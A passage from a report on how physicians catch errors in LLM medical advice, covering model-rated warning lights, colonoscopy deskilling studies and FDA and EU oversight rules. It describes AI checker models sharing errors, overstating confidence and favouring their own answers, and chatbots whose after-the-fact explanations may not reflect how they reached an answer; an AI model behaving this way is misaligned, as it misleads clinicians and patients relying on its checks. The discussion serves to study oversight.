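GPT-5.1 was both the adviser and one of the three raters, so only two raters were assessing another model's advice. The ratings that determine the light's color may also be too high. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* cites recent research suggesting that LLMs can estimate what they know to some extent but may systematically overestimate it. If all three models routinely give ratings of 95%, the light will be orange whether the dose is right or wrong.

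#### When the checking models share the error

Several models can catch more errors than one if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three models misses a certain kind of error one time in five. If their misses are independent, all three will miss it only once in 125 times. If they have all learned the same outdated advice, they will still all miss it one time in five, and adding more models with the same training will not help.

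The models might share an error such as the hepatitis threshold. Three models trained before March 2024 could all have approved a recommendation to leave the 36-year-old man untreated, and the light would have made the bad advice look checked. Wu and colleagues found in NOHARM that combining different models reduced errors, so models evidently do not share all their mistakes. Averaging can also hide a useful disagreement. If two models rate the recommendation 100% and the third, which has found the new guideline, rates it 75%, the average is about 92%, which is still orange if the baseline is 90%.

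The light's task was probably easier because the researchers planted the errors in the recommendations, so GPT-5.1 was judging mistakes it had not made. In practice, it would be rating its own mistakes, and whatever led it to a wrong dose might also lead it to approve that dose. In Feng and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers.

#### Where did the gain come from?

The published summary gives only the overall difference in scores, which does not show whether the warnings worked by exposing errors. If the warnings had no effect on scores for the three sound recommendations, physicians must have gained about 15 points on the three flawed ones. But reassuring lights may also have encouraged physicians to accept good advice they would otherwise have rejected, or shown them which cases deserved more of their time. The protocol includes a plan to compare the effect across colours.

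In the group's first trial, planted errors lowered scores by 14 points. A gain of 7.6 points would offset just over half of that loss, but the two trials involved different physicians, advice and models. Every physician in the second group saw the accuracy figure and the light together, so it is unclear from this trial whether either would have worked alone.

The lights may be less useful in a clinic, where errors should be rarer. Suppose a light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and, mistakenly, for 10% of right ones:

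| | Trial with half of the advice wrong | Clinic with 5% of the advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations, per 1,000 | 500 | 50 |
| Red lights on wrong advice | 400 | 40 |
| Red lights on right advice | 50 | 95 |
| Share of red lights that are justified | 89% | 30% |

Red lights are nearly always justified in the trial, but more than two thirds of them would be false alarms in the clinic. Physicians might then come to dismiss them, as they do many drug alerts.

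### Do physicians learn from results?

Physicians would find it hard to judge how far to trust a source from what happens to their patients. In a hypothetical case, 10% of patients like the woman with failing kidneys bleed seriously within a year on the full dose of dabigatran, compared with 5% on the right dose. A surgeon who treats four such patients a year would expect one serious bleed every two and a half years if he followed the wrong advice and one every five years if he did not. He could work for decades without noticing the difference, partly because some of the patients who bled would be treated at another hospital.

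Physicians may not learn from results even when the results are clear and immediate. In an experiment by Vinas and colleagues, physicians found out immediately whether each of 60 patients had recovered, but they still believed a worthless AI classification.

Feedback might do more if it told physicians the right answer to each case. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) used this kind of feedback in an experiment. Participants judged whether pictures of blood cells showed blasts, which are immature cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. They first trained with the correct answer shown after every picture, then practised with an AI's prediction after every picture, and finally took a test without feedback.

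The researchers were interested in *calibration*, which is how closely people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. They used a measure called reliability, on which 0 is perfect:

reliability = average of (stated probability − actual frequency)²

If someone gives a group of cells an 80% chance of being blasts and 60% are, the group contributes 0.2², or 0.04, to the reliability score. The AI's original predictions had a reliability score of 0.036, equivalent to a typical error of about 19 percentage points.

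Calibration improved only among participants who had practised with the AI's original predictions, which were less well calibrated than the alternative. Their calibration approached but did not reach the AI's, and they became little or no better than the other participants at telling blasts from other cells. Better-calibrated advice therefore does not necessarily produce better-calibrated people. The result is weak evidence about feedback on outcomes, though, because the groups saw different AI predictions and classifying cells in a laboratory is very different from choosing a treatment.

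Someone can become better calibrated just by stating less extreme probabilities, without getting better at recognising which of an LLM's answers are wrong.

Research with clinicians has not gone much further. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found that clinicians' trust was suitably aligned with the AI's ability in 11 of 57 studies. It lists feedback on the system's performance as one of several influences, including explanations and confidence signals, so it does not isolate the effect of feedback. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) followed trust and acceptance over 21 successive cases, but only nine of its 68 participants were physicians and the rest were nurses.

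Clinicians at Penda Health resolved more of an LLM's alerts after managers told them how often they left alerts unresolved. Because this feedback covered whether clinicians responded to the alerts and not whether the alerts were correct, it could lead them to accept more bad advice along with the good.

### Does long use weaken the ability to catch errors?

Physicians need some skill to notice that an LLM is wrong, and they might lose it if they stop practising. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find *adenomas* (growths that can turn into cancer). AI programs can mark suspected growths on the screen.

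In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI program for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, whether an examination used the program depended on its date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the program's introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

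Before endoscopists had the AI program, they found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). After it was introduced, they found one in 22.4% (145 of 648) when they worked without it, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex (odds ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.89). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists who are used to AI support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it.

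#### Other explanations

Endoscopists also found adenomas in a smaller share of patients with the AI on (25.3%) than before it was introduced (28.4%). They may have lost skill, with the AI making up only part of the loss, or something else may have lowered detection both with and without AI. The difference could also be due to chance.

The centres' workload is one possible explanation. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 of the study's examinations before the AI arrived and 1,382 after. The later patients may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed, and busier endoscopists may have hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, an appraisal for the American College of Gastroenterology, notes that the researchers did not report withdrawal time, the time an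 endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out. Endoscopists usually find fewer adenomas when they spend less time on this inspection.

The drop was also largest at centres that had initially found the most adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed, at 0.062 and 0.063.

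#### The replies

In a letter published under the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias from *skill reallocation*, in which clinicians practise a task less because a tool does it reliably and turn their attention to other tasks. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden folds of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues do not think this is harmful in itself, but they consider it unsafe when hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is off or misleading. They recommend regular practice without AI and separate checks of performance with and without it.

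Two other physicians replied that AI may change how endoscopists view the screen, citing an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less across it when a program was marking polyps. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that their work was "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to test whether the effect is real.

Later evidence is mixed. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), written by the researchers behind a long-term study in Japan, reports that detection held up without evidence of deskilling. Endoscopists with high detection rates kept their improved performance when the AI was off, which may mean that they had learned from it. Like the Polish study, this one was observational, so it has some of the same weaknesses. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, describes the research on deskilling as inconsistent and cites a prospective trial that found neither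 a gain nor a loss of skill.

#### From finding polyps to catching a wrong dose

These findings may not carry over to LLMs, because an endoscopist scans video for things she might miss, while a physician reading an LLM's answer has to judge an argument. Physicians have also looked up doses in references for decades instead of memorising them all, and few people consider that a dangerous loss of skill.

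However, an LLM could weaken a different skill: fitting general advice to individual patients. A surgeon who leaves this to a chatbot gets less practice and might become less likely to notice when the chatbot applies the wrong advice. This risk is plausible, but the colonoscopy studies do not test it.

Endoscopists also have a better chance than physicians using LLMs of noticing a decline in their performance. Zhou's unit at Stanford measures how often each endoscopist finds adenomas, tells them the result and works to improve low rates. A physician who asks an LLM about anticoagulants has no comparable figure for how many wrong answers she accepted.

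### What the law expects physicians to check

American and European rules on medical software both rely heavily on a person reviewing its output. They differ in whether they only make that review possible or also require someone to prepare for it.

A 2016 American law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, software must support a health professional's decision without analysing medical images or signals. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that she does not have to rely primarily on them. In its guidance on the exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that developers explain in plain language the software's purpose, inputs, method, testing and limits.

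The 2026 version is less strict than its predecessor about software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements on some of this software, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. That could suit LLM tools, which often give a single answer. It also makes the physician's own review more important, because she no longer has a list of alternatives to prompt her.

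Under the FDA's test, a physician must be able to review the basis of the advice, but the company does not have to show that physicians actually review it or catch errors when they do. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians rated every cited passage and still changed some right answers to the LLM's wrong ones. Software could therefore meet the FDA's transparency conditions without solving this problem.

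A retrieval tool can at least point to papers. A general chatbot may base an answer on little more than patterns in its training, and an explanation it writes afterwards may not describe how it reached the answer. Whether the FDA regulates such a chatbot depends largely on the purpose its maker offers it for, so a physician can use a general product for a medical question even if it has never passed this test.

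The American disclosure rule, HTI-1, required companies that supply predictive decision support tools as part of certified electronic health records to give users access to information about those tools from January 2025, including their purpose, the data behind them, uses to avoid, test results and plans for updates. The rule's definition of a predictive tool is broad enough to include LLMs. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing these "model card" requirements, arguing that they burdened developers.

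Disclosure of this kind could help a hospital decide whether to buy a tool, but it does not show whether a specific dose is right for a specific patient. It also does not cover a chatbot that a physician opens on her own phone.

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including emergency triage systems and many AI medical devices. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, understand their limits and override them. It also names automation bias as something developers should help overseers stay aware of. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

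These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a July amendment delayed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, it delayed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

| Rule | Who has to act | What it assumes about checking |
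|---|---|---|
| FDA test of independent review | The developer makes the basis of the advice available | The physician will use it |
| HTI-1 disclosure | The supplier of the record makes facts about the tool available | Someone at the hospital will read them |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The developer makes oversight possible, and the hospital assigns trained people | People can catch errors if they have the training and authority |
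| AI Act, Article 20 | The developer corrects or withdraws a system that breaks the Act's rules | Nothing about the individual physician |

Article 20 of the EU AI Act is the closest equivalent to an erratum. A developer who has reason to think that a high-risk system does not meet the Act's requirements must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, and inform the organisations that use it where applicable. A single wrong dose may not trigger this duty. Even if it did, the notice would go to the hospital, which would still have to find out which physicians had read the answer and which patients they had treated.
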